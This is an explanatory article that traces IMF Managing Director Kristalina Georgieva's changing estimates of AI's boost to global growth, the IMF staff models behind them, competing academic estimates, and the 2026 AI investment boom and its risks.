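# Kristalina Georgieva on AI, productivity and global growth

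## What Georgieva says AI could add to growth

Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian economist, has been managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) since 2019. The IMF advises its 191 member countries on economic policy, lends to those that run short of money and publishes forecasts for the world economy. Since January 2024, Georgieva has argued in speeches, articles and interviews that artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up global growth after a long slow spell, and that government policies will decide how widely people share the gains.

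Georgieva often cites figures from IMF staff reports at summits and in newspapers. Staff economists sign their chapters of the World Economic Outlook (WEO), the IMF's main forecasting report, and explain the data, method and conditions behind their estimates. Georgieva presents the figures more briefly and sometimes omits the conditions. In *AI Will Transform the Global Economy* (2024), an article reprinted by the website Global Issues, she credited the estimates of affected jobs to "IMF staff". By 2025 and 2026 she was more likely to say "our assessment" or "we say".

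A few terms carry most of the argument. Productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, so an economy's growth is roughly the growth of its workforce plus the growth of its productivity. Workers can produce more because they have more equipment and software, or because they get more out of what they already have. Economists isolate the second part as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain:

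growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital's share of output × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour)

Economists measure the effect of AI or of a policy against a forecast called the baseline. A percentage point is the unit for a change in a rate. If growth goes from 3.0 to 3.8 percent, it rises by 0.8 percentage points, whereas a rise of 0.8 percent would take it only to 3.024 percent. In conversation, Georgieva tends to say "percent" when she means percentage points.

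### Why she wants faster growth

The fullest staff account of the slowdown is a chapter of the April 2024 WEO. In it, Li, Maggi and colleagues (2024) projected that without timely policy changes or a boost from emerging technologies, global growth would be 2.8 percent by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 3.8 percent in 2000–19.

Li and colleagues also split past growth in 140 countries into the three parts of the equation above, and found that weaker TFP growth explained more than half of the decline. In advanced economies, TFP growth fell from 1.3 percent a year in 1995–2000 to 0.2 percent after the pandemic, and in emerging market economies it fell from 2.5 percent in 2001–07 to 0.7 percent. This was partly because capital and workers stayed in less productive firms when better ones could have used them, which lowered TFP growth by an estimated 0.6 percentage points a year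 in the economies studied. They expected the world's labour supply to be growing by just 0.3 percent a year by 2030, less than a third of its pace in the decade before the pandemic. Most future growth therefore has to come from productivity, and AI is one of the few candidates for raising it quickly.

Georgieva had reached the same conclusion some months earlier, in a January 2024 interview with Agence France-Presse (AFP) carried by Daily Sabah (2024). "God, how much we need it," she said of an AI-related lift to productivity. She added that without some way to unlock productivity, the world was not in for "a great story".

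Georgieva also wants faster growth because of public debt. In January 2026, just after the IMF raised its growth forecast for the year to 3.3 percent, she called that "beautiful but not enough" because growth at that pace would not reduce the burden of government debt (Fortune, 2026). Public debt is usually measured as a share of GDP, so faster growth shrinks the burden even if the government repays nothing. In *Opportunity in a Time of Change* (2025), a speech she gave ahead of the IMF's Annual Meetings that October, she cited a projection that global public debt would exceed 100 percent of GDP by 2029. She put a lasting rise in growth first among her medium-term goals because it would bring jobs and tax revenue and help reduce the debt burden.

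### How the figure changed

The January 2024 article contains no estimate of AI's effect on growth. Georgieva wrote that AI could "jumpstart productivity, boost global growth and raise incomes around the world", but that the net effect was hard to foresee. That November, in her *Opening Remarks at the 12th IMF Statistical Forum* (2024), she said call centres had reported productivity gains of 34 percent among new and lower-skilled workers, but she did not extend this figure to the world economy. She also asked the statisticians how to make sure they captured AI's effect on productivity.

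At a press briefing on 16 October 2025, Georgieva said AI would contribute "somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8 percent" to global growth, which she described as "stuck at around 3 percent", in a clip that accompanies CCTV+'s *AI both opportunity, risk for world economy* (2025). The range comes from IMF staff modelling. According to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025), the size of the gain would depend on whether there is enough energy to run AI at scale and whether AI spreads across enough sectors to lift productivity.

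Three months later, Georgieva left out the lower end of the range. In a World Economic Forum (2026) podcast interview at Davos in January 2026, she said that AI "can lift up growth by 0.8%, almost a percentage point". She still made this conditional on people deploying the technology in a "well-calibrated, thoughtful manner".

In February 2026, Georgieva used the 0.8 figure at least three times, with different wording each time. On 3 February in Dubai, in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Enhancing Countries' Preparedness* (2026), she spoke of a boost to global productivity of up to 0.8 percentage points a year, which could lift growth above its pre-pandemic pace. Channel Africa's report on the same speech, *IMF Chief urges policymakers to prepare for AI's economic disruption, opportunities*, makes the gain conditional on supportive policies. On 19 February, according to the prepared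 text in the IMF's *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026), she said AI had the potential to raise annual GDP growth, rather than productivity, by up to 0.8 percentage points. A day later in New Delhi, she left out "up to". The Pioneer's *AI could lift global growth by 0.8%, says IMF Chief* (2026) quotes her as saying AI can lift growth by "almost a percentage point. We say 0.8 per cent", and she added that the world would then grow faster than it did before COVID.

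Productivity and GDP growth rise by the same amount only if AI doesn't change the number of people at work or the hours they work. If AI raises output per worker by 0.8 points a year but some of the people it displaces never find another job, GDP growth rises by less than 0.8 points. Georgieva plainly thinks higher productivity leads to higher growth, and for the world as a whole it may, but her Dubai and New Delhi figures are interchangeable only if AI doesn't reduce employment.

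In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, published on 15 October 2026, Georgieva wrote that AI could add "on the order of half a percentage point" to global growth each year for the next ten years. This is her latest global figure, and it is lower than the earlier 0.8. It covers future productivity gains, which she calls a supply shock (a sudden change in what economies can produce), and excludes the investment boom that is already lifting growth.

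Georgieva said "up to 0.8" in February and "on the order of half a point" in October. She did not explain the change, and nothing she has said indicates that she lowered her estimate. The first figure is a ceiling and the second sounds like a central guess, so both can be true of one estimate. Half a point is also close to the middle of the range she gave in 2025. The change did leave audiences with a different impression, because in October they heard something nearer the expected case than the best case she gave in February.

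### The figures for Asia

Georgieva also gave regional numbers at the Annual Meetings in Bangkok that week, but press reports differ on what they measure. *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, describes the investment boom as a demand shock, a sudden change in spending, that could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in advanced Asian economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points in emerging ones. But when she launched an IMF book on Asia the same day, 12 October, she tied the figure for advanced Asia to productivity. AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026) quotes her as saying that countries that captured the productivity gain would "more than offset the demographic pressure" of ageing.

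The productivity reading is more likely. A month earlier, Krishna Srinivasan, director of the IMF's Asia and Pacific department, had put the gain from AI and related technologies at 0.2 to 1 percentage point a year for Asia as a whole, according to Times of Oman's *AI could add up to 1 percentage point to Asia's growth annually* (2026). Georgieva's two ranges together cover exactly that span, and Srinivasan's argument was about productivity and a shrinking population.

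Whether the gain exceeds the drag from ageing depends on the country. Srinivasan put the drag from population decline across Asia at around 0.3 points a year by 2050, which even a half-point gain would cover. The book's findings are worse for the oldest societies. China, Japan and South Korea could lose nearly 25 percent of their working population by 2050, a fall of a little over 1 percent a year. If labour's share of output is about 60 percent, a common rule of thumb, the loss takes some 0.7 points a year off growth, before counting any effect on investment. In Japan or South Korea, the gain would therefore exceed the drag at the top of Georgieva's range but not at the bottom.

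### What a fraction of a point is worth

Half a percentage point a year is small next to the gains that AI companies talk about, but it compounds. If world output starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year, it reaches 134.4 after ten years. At 3.1 percent it reaches 135.7, at 3.5 percent 141.1 and at 3.8 percent 145.2. So an extra 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8 points a year leaves the world about 1, 5 or 8 percent richer after a decade than it would have been.

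The bottom of the 2025 range is thus almost negligible in a ten-year forecast, while the top is a large gain for an economic policy to achieve. The IMF estimates that deeper regional trade agreements, which Georgieva also recommends to Asia, could raise the region's GDP by about 1.8 percent in the long run, as a one-time gain. Extra growth of half a point a year would add nearly three times as much over ten years. Half a point is also almost as much as the yearly loss that Li and colleagues attributed to capital and labour being in the wrong firms.

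These calculations assume that growth is the full half point higher from the first year. Georgieva wrote in October 2026 that technological transformations "rarely happen overnight". If the extra half point came only in the second half of the decade, output at the end of the decade would be about 2.5 percent higher instead of 5 percent.

### Faster than before the pandemic?

Georgieva's boldest claim about the size of the gain, made in February 2026, is that 0.8 points would make the world grow faster than it did before COVID. Whether it would depends on the baseline growth rate. The April 2024 WEO includes two baselines. Li and colleagues' scenario, which makes cautious assumptions about technology, gives 2.8 percent by the end of the decade. The report's regular five-year forecast was 3.1 percent for 2029, according to an AFP story published in The Jordan Times as *IMF ups global growth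 forecast but signals medium-term pessimism* (2024). Georgieva has used two others, roughly 3 percent over the medium term in her October 2025 speech and 3.3 percent for 2026 at Davos.

| Baseline | Growth without the gain | With 0.5 points more | With 0.8 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the decade, Li and colleagues | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Medium term, October 2025 speech | about 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
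| 2029, April 2024 WEO forecast | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 2026, January 2026 forecast | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

*Percent a year. The 2000–19 average was 3.8.*

Adding 0.8 points leaves growth below the pre-pandemic rate on the first baseline, equal to it on the second and above it on the other two, so the claim holds only on those two. In October 2025, however, Georgieva gave a slightly lower pre-pandemic rate, 3.7 percent, which growth on the second baseline would narrowly exceed.

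She probably had the last row in mind. In the Davos interview she compared 3.3 percent with the historical 3.8, said that the world falls short of that average year after year, and offered AI's 0.8 points as a way to close the gap. Adding 0.8 to 3.3 gives 4.1, which makes her claim right by a comfortable margin. But 3.3 percent was a forecast for a single year. The IMF had cut it to 3 percent by July 2026, and in October Georgieva told the plenary session in Bangkok that the estimate was 3.1, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom at Bangkok* (2026).

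Another problem with using the 2026 figure as a baseline is that it already includes the effect of AI investment, which Georgieva credits with keeping growth at around 3 percent despite an energy shock. If that spending fades before the productivity gains arrive, they will be added to a growth rate below 3.1 percent. Li and colleagues' 2.8 percent is a cleaner starting point because they left out any boost from new technology, and adding even the full 0.8 points to it leaves growth below the old average. Adding the half point from Georgieva's October article gives 3.8 percent only if the starting point is the January forecast, which the IMF has since cut.

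## How IMF staff estimated the gain

Georgieva's range of 0.1 to 0.8 points comes from a two-page box in the April 2024 WEO chapter by Li and colleagues. The IMF economist Marina Tavares wrote the box, taking the job figures from *Gen-AI* (2024), an earlier paper she wrote with Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and other colleagues. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli published a full version of the model in *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025). Both papers include a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the IMF's, so Georgieva's "we say" gives the range more official weight than it originally had.

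### Which jobs AI affects

Tavares began with exposure, the degree to which AI can perform or assist the tasks of a job. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built the measure by comparing the capabilities of AI applications with the abilities each occupation requires, using O*NET, a public database of American occupations. On this measure, AI could change about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging market economies and 26 percent in low-income countries.

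Exposed jobs won't necessarily be lost, so IMF researchers also scored complementarity, the likelihood that AI helps the worker in an exposed job instead of replacing them. They based the scores on O*NET's descriptions of work settings. Managers and professionals score high, while clerks and administrators score low. In advanced economies, 27 percent of workers have jobs with both high exposure and high complementarity, compared with 16 percent in emerging markets and 8 percent in low-income countries. Exposed jobs make up a smaller share of employment in poorer countries, and AI is less likely to help the people who hold them.

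Neither score measures what has happened to any worker. Everyone in an occupation also gets the same score, which Rockall and colleagues call a first-order approximation.

### From jobs to output

In the model, each occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines and software, which economists count as capital, do some of them, and AI enlarges the share they can do. Pay in an occupation then follows a simple rule:

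wage = (1 − share of tasks done by capital) × occupation's share of total output × total output ÷ number of workers in the occupation

AI affects pay through three channels, each changing one part of this rule. When tasks move from workers to AI, the first term shrinks and pay falls. When AI assists workers, what they produce is worth more and their occupation's share of output rises, at the expense of other occupations. A general productivity gain raises total output, which leads firms to invest more and increases demand for labour everywhere.

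In the published model, workers lose tasks and some lose pay, but all of them stay employed in the same occupation, so output and output per worker rise by the same percentage. Li and colleagues make the same switch as Georgieva, presenting 0.1 to 0.8 as a gain in productivity in the box and as a gain in growth in the main text.

Tavares fitted the model to the United Kingdom, which is highly exposed to AI and has detailed data on what households own. In the high-complementarity scenario, where AI mostly strengthens the jobs it assists, British output eventually rises by almost 10 percent. In the high-productivity scenario, AI also makes the whole economy more productive, so output rises by 16 percent and TFP by almost 4 percent.

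Over ten years, a 10 percent rise is about 1.0 percent a year and a 16 percent rise is 1.5 percent. Tavares gives a close range for Britain, 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year, so she seems to have put nearly all of the gain into one decade. She writes that it comes "primarily in the first decade". But the published model compares an economy in 2014 with one in 2048, after AI has fully spread. Over those 34 years, the same gains would average only 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year.

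### Why output rises more than TFP

Most of the extra output comes from capital deepening, a rise in the amount of equipment, software and other capital per worker. Because the number of workers is fixed, only TFP and capital can raise output. In the high-productivity scenario, TFP accounts for almost 4 of the 16 percentage points and capital for about 12. If capital earns 40 percent of income, the capital stock has to grow by roughly 30 percent to add those 12 points.

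A rise in TFP would not normally bring that much investment. In a textbook growth model with the same capital share, 4 percent more TFP raises output by 6 or 7 percent once firms have finished investing in response. AI has a larger effect because it also lets firms use capital for new tasks, so they want more of it per unit of output. If a country's output rises by 16 percent this way, its efficiency rises by less, because part of the gain comes from data centres and software that someone has to pay for and keep replacing.

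Rockall and colleagues write that they do not know how far AI will raise capital's share of income, so they assume a rise of 5.5 percentage points, the increase they attribute to automation in Britain between 1980 and 2014. Under that assumption, output rises by 10.6 percent, or by 12.2 percent (not 16) in the version closest to Tavares's high-productivity scenario. When they let firms choose how much AI to adopt, capital's share rises by 10.2 percentage points and output by 20.7 percent, while TFP rises by only 1.7 percent.

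IMF staff have since recalibrated the model. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) assume that AI will spread twice as fast as automation did and reach its full scale in 17 years. They also assume that it will raise capital's share by about 10 points, which they say is how much the share rose in Britain between 1980 and 2014. Rockall's paper had put that rise at 5.5 points. They estimate that output will be 8 percent higher after ten years and TFP 1.4 percent higher. The output gain is a little under 0.8 percent a year, which is below the bottom of Tavares's range for Britain, even with faster adoption. The estimate also assumes that Britain has dealt with its planning delays, high energy costs and shortage of finance for growing firms.

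Bellon and colleagues add that their result is broadly in line with the WEO's regular forecast. IMF staff add AI gains to that forecast gradually as evidence appears, so adding the full gain on top would count some of it twice, at least for Britain.

### From Britain to the world

Tavares estimated that many emerging and developing economies would gain less than half as much as Britain. Fewer of their workers have jobs that AI is likely to assist, and the countries are less prepared to adopt it. She estimated a global gain of 0.1 to 0.8 percent a year over a decade but did not say how she combined the country estimates.

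The chapter cites an online annex, the IMF's *Slowdown in Global Medium-Term Growth* (2024), for the methods behind its growth scenarios. The annex has entries for labour force participation, migration, structural reform, the use of talent, public debt and trade fragmentation, but none for AI. The IMF has therefore not fully disclosed how its staff derived the world range from the British figures.

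A rough calculation suggests what IMF staff assumed. Advanced economies produce about 40 percent of world output at purchasing power parity, the measure the IMF uses. If they all gained as much as Britain and the rest of the world gained half as much, world gains would range from about 0.6 to 1.05 percent a year. If the rest of the world gained nothing, the range would be about 0.4 to 0.6 percent. The published upper figure of 0.8 lies between these two cases, but the lower figure of 0.1 is below both. Li and colleagues attribute the width of the published range to how widely AI spreads and whether it replaces or assists workers, so the low end probably assumes slow adoption even in rich countries. The upper end looks less well supported than the lower one, since Cerutti, Pascual and colleagues, in *The global impact of AI*, later found a world GDP gain equal to only 0.1 to 0.4 points a year.

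### AI beside the other scenarios

AI is one of seven influences on growth that Li and colleagues compared with their 2.8 percent baseline for 2030.

| Scenario | Effect on global growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Structural reforms that help capital and workers move to better firms | +1.2 |
| AI adoption | +0.1 to +0.8 |
| Better use of talent in emerging and developing economies | +0.25 |
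| More migration to advanced economies | +0.2 |
| Higher labour force participation | +0.16 |
| Persistently high public debt | −0.05 to −0.15 |
| Trade and investment splitting into blocs | −0.1 to −0.8 |

Structural reforms add 50 percent more to growth than the upper estimate for AI. In the reform scenario, countries close 15 percent of their gap with the United States in areas such as competition, labour rules, trade and finance. This raises TFP growth by 0.7 points, and the resulting investment brings the total gain to 1.2 points. A severe split in world trade would cancel out the gain from AI even at its upper estimate.

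The reform estimate is also uncertain. According to the IMF annex, only about one in ten of the ten-year policy changes recorded between 1988 and 2018 was as large as the one it assumes. Staff also took correlations across 20 economies "at face value" and extended the result to the world. Still, governments can decide to reform, whereas the AI estimate depends heavily on how fast firms adopt a technology that was still new when Tavares wrote.

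### Why a call-centre result does not scale up

The 34 percent gain Georgieva cited for new and lower-skilled call-centre workers matches the result of a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They studied an American customer-service firm where an AI tool suggested replies for staff to send. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) reports that productivity among all staff with the tool rose by 14 percent in the first month, and that the gain settled at about 25 percent after three months.

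A gain in one task is also smaller when spread over a whole job. The essay *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with colleagues. If coding takes half the week, doubling its speed frees a quarter of the week.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a formula that shows how quickly such a gain shrinks across an economy:

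TFP gain = share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost × labour cost saved per task × labour's share of the value of exposed work

The table shows the results for Acemoglu's inputs, for the same inputs with the 34 percent call-centre gain, and for Aghion and Bunel's central case.

| Input | Acemoglu | Acemoglu with the call-centre gain | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|
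| GDP from exposed tasks | 19.9% | 19.9% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved per task | 27% | 34% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain after ten years | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Under Acemoglu's other assumptions, TFP growth would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points a year even if every worker doing an exposed task gained as much as the call-centre beginners.

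### Lower and higher estimates

Acemoglu's figure is low because he assumes that few tasks are exposed to AI and that using it is worth the cost in fewer than a quarter of those. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the gain somewhat higher once investment is included, at 1.1 to 1.6 percent of GDP over ten years. That is 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, around the bottom of the IMF's world range.

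Aghion and Bunel get a TFP gain almost ten times as large from the same formula. The largest difference is their exposure figure of 60 percent, which comes from the same IMF research that Tavares used. It is also their weakest input, because it counts jobs that AI could affect, while the formula uses the value of the tasks AI could do, and they assume the two are similar. With Acemoglu's exposure figure and their other inputs, the gain would be about 0.23 points a year. They also estimate separately, from history, that productivity growth would rise by 0.8 points a year if AI matched the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and by 1.3 if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s.

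Comparing these figures with Georgieva's 0.8 can mislead, because hers includes capital deepening and these, apart from the historical comparison, do not. Bellon and colleagues estimate a TFP gain of 1.4 percent for Britain, or 0.14 points a year. Excluding capital deepening, the latest IMF staff estimate for Britain is therefore much closer to Acemoglu's estimate than to the French economists'.

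Some recent estimates are higher still. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, assume that AI improves the process of invention as well as everyday production. They find that software and software research accounted for half of the 2 percent annual growth in US labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, though not all of that software is AI. A notice for a talk by their co-author Jonathan Haskel at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, gives a central estimate of up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. This assumes that recent trends in software and related investment continue.

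The AI company Anthropic estimates a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026). It uses the same framework as Acemoglu but draws its inputs from records of how people use its Claude models. People tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well, so these records may overstate the saving on work in general. Anthropic also sells Claude. Bellon and colleagues found estimates of the ten-year TFP gain ranging from below 1 percent to 35 percent. The highest would add about 3 points a year, roughly doubling world growth.

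### What a 2024 calibration misses

The task studies behind most of these estimates date from 2023 and tested AI as an assistant that drafted replies, documents or code. AI agents now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When an agent does the whole task, it can save far more than the 27 percent of labour cost that Acemoglu assumes and that Bellon and colleagues still use in their July 2026 model.

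The price of using AI has also fallen faster than expected. In their central case, Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which makes AI worth using for half of exposed tasks within a decade. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, that share would be about 80 percent. Bellon and colleagues cite a fall of roughly 90 percent a year in the cost of using AI models. If AI is worth using for 80 percent of exposed tasks, the central estimate rises from 0.68 to 1.1 percentage points a year, and if the saving per task also doubles to 80 percent, it reaches 2.2. The last figure is only a rough guide, because the formula is an approximation for small changes, but it is far above any global estimate the IMF has published.

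The estimates also leave out some kinds of gain. Rockall and colleagues do not count new products and occupations, and Aghion and Bunel exclude the use of AI to produce ideas. The second omission could matter most in the long run, because faster invention could raise growth permanently, while automating existing work raises it only until every firm has done so.

Even after a model can do the work, the gains take time to reach GDP. An agent that writes all of a developer's code at no cost can at most double the output of someone who spends half the week coding, and only if code reviews keep pace. In medicine and law, a qualified professional may still have to take responsibility for each decision. Firms also need specialists to connect AI to their own data and systems, and Bellon and colleagues expect competition for them to push up the cost of adoption even as the technology gets cheaper.

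Aghion and Bunel recount that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Early electrified factories kept the layout of the water mill, with machines lined up along one central shaft. The gains came in the 1910s, when small motors let each machine run on its own and owners could rearrange the factory floor. AI is spreading faster. The share of British businesses using it almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 34 percent by the middle of that year. But the surveys behind these figures count any use, so they include firms where a few employees draft emails with AI and the work has not yet been reorganized.

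## The investment boom and the productivity still to come

The IMF's models describe what happens once firms use AI in their work, but most of what AI adds to growth in 2026 comes from building it. In her October 2026 article, Georgieva expected investment in AI to exceed the sums that went into the railroads, the electricity grid and the internet. She called the boom a positive demand shock that is lifting growth now, especially in the United States and the Asian countries that supply the hardware. Her half-point estimate covers only the supply shock that comes later, when AI raises productivity. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) describes the same sequence, with investment first and productivity over the medium term.

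### What a data centre adds

Suppose an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre, $6 billion of it on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so American GDP rises by $4 billion. The other $6 billion is output in the countries that made the equipment. GDP would rise just as much that year even if nobody ever used the data centre.

Productivity depends on what customers do with the computing power. If an insurer pays $1 million a year for an AI service but still settles the same number of claims with the same staff, the AI company's sales and the insurer's costs both rise, and the economy produces no more than before. Output per worker rises if the staff settle more claims, or if fewer people settle the same number.

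The boom's effect on growth also fades sooner than the spending does, so growth can slow even if spending only levels off. If a country spends 1 percent of GDP on domestically built data centres one year and 1.5 percent the next, the increase adds about half a point to growth. If spending then stays at 1.5 percent, it adds almost nothing to growth in the third year. A return to 1 percent would take half a point off.

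### The 2026 forecasts

IMF staff changed their forecast for the world economy three times in 2026, mostly because of a war in the Middle East that closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. The strait had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil.

| WEO edition | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| April | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| July | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| October | 3.1 | 3.4 |

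*Percent a year. Growth in 2025 was 3.5 percent, according to the July and October editions.*

In the Reuters report *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, Lawder (2026) attributes October's small improvement largely to investment in AI infrastructure. That investment led the IMF to raise its forecasts for hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

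AI offset only part of the damage, since growth still fell by 0.4 points from 2025. Changes in the oil market also offset much of it. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), IMF staff estimated that closing the strait would have reduced global growth by 0.9 points if nobody had found other supplies. Gulf producers rerouted exports, other countries pumped more and buyers ran down their stocks. These responses and the world economy's lower dependence on oil reduced the loss to about 0.3 points, before counting any boost from AI.

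Growth is also coming from fewer economies. In October, 32 supplied 95 percent of it, compared with 54 in April. AI is one reason, as the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026, Associated Press). But the war would have reduced the number even without AI. Xinhua also reports that IMF staff expect Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3 percent and those of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar by more than 10 percent each.

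Figures for the first quarter of 2026 show the hardware effect more directly. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published in July, compares annualized growth with the staff's April forecasts. The four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) beat their forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3. South Korea, which depends heavily on energy from the Middle East, grew 7.5 percent instead of the expected 1.8.

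These forecasts do not appear to include the productivity gains Georgieva hopes for. In July, IMF staff assumed that the AI boom would moderate and that there would be "no exogenous boost to productivity growth". This means the forecast includes gains already present in a country's data but adds nothing further for AI. Kurtenbach reports that the October forecast again assumes a more moderate boom. IMF staff probably kept the productivity assumption as well, since they left their growth forecast for 2027 at 3.4 percent.

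That faster growth in 2027 depends on the strait reopening and is not a sign of AI raising productivity. In the July forecast, growth in the Middle East and Central Asia rises from 0.7 percent in 2026 to 6.5 percent in 2027. In the October forecast, growth in advanced economies, which do much of the AI investing, slows from 2.1 to 1.9 percent.

### How the boom could fail

The first danger Georgieva lists is that AI developers' revenue or earnings fall well short of expectations. Share prices would drop, and companies would have less reason and less money to keep building. IMF staff had already warned in January 2026 that growth could suffer if the expected productivity gains did not arrive, according to Central Banking's *Tech-driven global growth vulnerable to shocks, IMF warns*.

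Profits could also disappoint even if the technology works. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that competition could push down AI companies' markups and trigger an abrupt market correction "even if productivity gains are realized". This is a serious possibility because the price of using AI has been falling steeply. Lower prices help businesses that buy AI, such as insurers, but hurt companies that borrowed to supply it. Investors in railways and internet cables suffered crashes, but the tracks and cables stayed in use for decades. AI chips age much faster, so a failed AI boom would leave users with less.

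Borrowing increases the danger if AI investment earns less than expected. Georgieva wrote that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, now issue 10 percent of new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 percent two years ago. Rating agencies consider these bonds unlikely to default, and many cautious investors hold them. A company that borrows to build owes the same payments even if customers don't come, so a bad year is harder to absorb than if it had built from its own profits.

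Georgieva also pointed to circular deals, in which hyperscalers invest in AI developers that then buy computing capacity from them. If a hyperscaler invests $5 billion in a developer that spends it all on the hyperscaler's computing capacity, the hyperscaler gains $5 billion in sales and a stake in a fast-growing company, though no outside customer has paid anything. The deal may still be sound, since the developer uses the computing power and may earn the money back. But it makes outside demand harder to judge. If the developer's customers spend less than expected, the hyperscaler loses a buyer and its stake falls in value.

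Losses could then spread abroad because foreign investors hold many AI assets. The July IMF update describes other routes. Households whose shares have fallen spend less, countries that export AI hardware lose orders, and nervous lenders charge more even to borrowers with no connection to technology. South Korea is exposed through its exports, and the IMF noted in July that a correction in the AI cycle could undo the country's improved outlook.

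IMF staff estimated the effect of such a failure in October. A sharp pullback in AI investment could lower asset prices and reduce global GDP by 1.1 percent and American GDP by 1.8 percent by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown* (2026). These are presumably differences from the baseline. If the loss built up evenly over 2027 and 2028, global growth would be a little over half a point lower each year, or about 2.9 percent in 2027 instead of 3.4. A half-point productivity gain would take more than two years to make that up. The world economy would still grow, but countries that rely on hardware exports could do much worse than average.

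The favourable outcome is a faster move from building AI to using it. In the July update, IMF staff wrote that this could strengthen medium-term growth, and more so if governments eased energy and infrastructure shortages and helped workers change industries. The main estimate of the gain is still the model-based range of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year. The gain would build gradually over a decade, while a market correction could do most of its damage within two years.

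Cyberattacks are a threat even if AI meets expectations. AI helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses in software, and Georgieva wrote that it compresses the contest between attack and defence "to machine speed". An attack that stopped payments or trading, or cut people off from their deposits, would cause immediate losses. A failure at one company or system that many banks rely on could make customers doubt other banks too. As models improve, this risk may grow along with the productivity gains.

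### Inflation and the November market fall

Positive demand and supply shocks both raise output but push prices in opposite directions. Building data centres increases demand for chips, electricity and construction workers before AI has helped anyone produce more, so prices tend to rise. Higher productivity later would lower costs. Georgieva wrote that data centres will use more electricity by 2030 than Japan does today, citing an International Energy Agency forecast that they will account for 3 percent of the world's consumption.

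Most of the rise in global inflation, from 4.1 percent in 2025 to a forecast 4.7 percent in 2026, comes from energy and food. AI adds to inflation where energy is expensive and the technology industry is booming, and the July IMF update says central banks in such places may need to do more to prevent overheating. In July, IMF staff expected US core inflation, which excludes energy and food, to return to target by the end of 2027. By October they had moved the date to mid-2028.

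On 5 November 2026 the three main American share indices had their largest one-day falls since April 2025, according to *IMF总裁：各国央行需考量AI驱动增长或放缓* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Reuters, as cited by EconoTimes, linked the fall in technology shares to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors thought could bring closer scrutiny of AI and slow the construction of data centres. Investors already doubted that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Some had bought shares with borrowed money and now faced margin calls, demands from lenders for more cash or collateral.

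The next day in Washington, Georgieva said that worries about overreliance on AI investment and about inflated asset prices were affecting markets worldwide, and that the volatility was likely to continue. She said central banks fighting "stubborn inflation" would need to consider any slowdown in AI-driven growth.

Her advice follows from the time interest rates take to work. A central bank that raises rates to cool an AI boom may not see the full effect for a year or more. If companies cut investment in the meantime, the higher rates will hit an economy that is already slowing. But if the bank waits for a slowdown and the boom continues, inflation will last longer. Georgieva did not predict whether the boom would continue, and she did not repeat the October estimate of a 1.1 percent loss. That scenario involves a sharp cut in investment itself, which is far more than one day's fall in share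 prices.

### Has investment already become productivity?

In April 2026 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that macroeconomic data did not yet reflect AI adoption, according to IANS's *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026).

The best evidence that the gains have begun comes from the United States. In July, Fortune (2026) listed "big gains in productivity" among the forces lifting American growth, and the IMF update also mentions "productivity strength" there. Bontadini and colleagues' finding about the contribution of software supports this too. Most users reach AI through computers and internet connections they already have, so some gains can come without the long rebuilding that factories needed to use electricity. Agents can now complete day-long software tasks, so software firms are probably producing more per worker than before.

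Official statistics may miss part of the gain. When employees spend months redesigning their work around AI, the firm pays their wages, but statisticians do not usually count the new way of working as an asset, so productivity looks worse during the change than it is.

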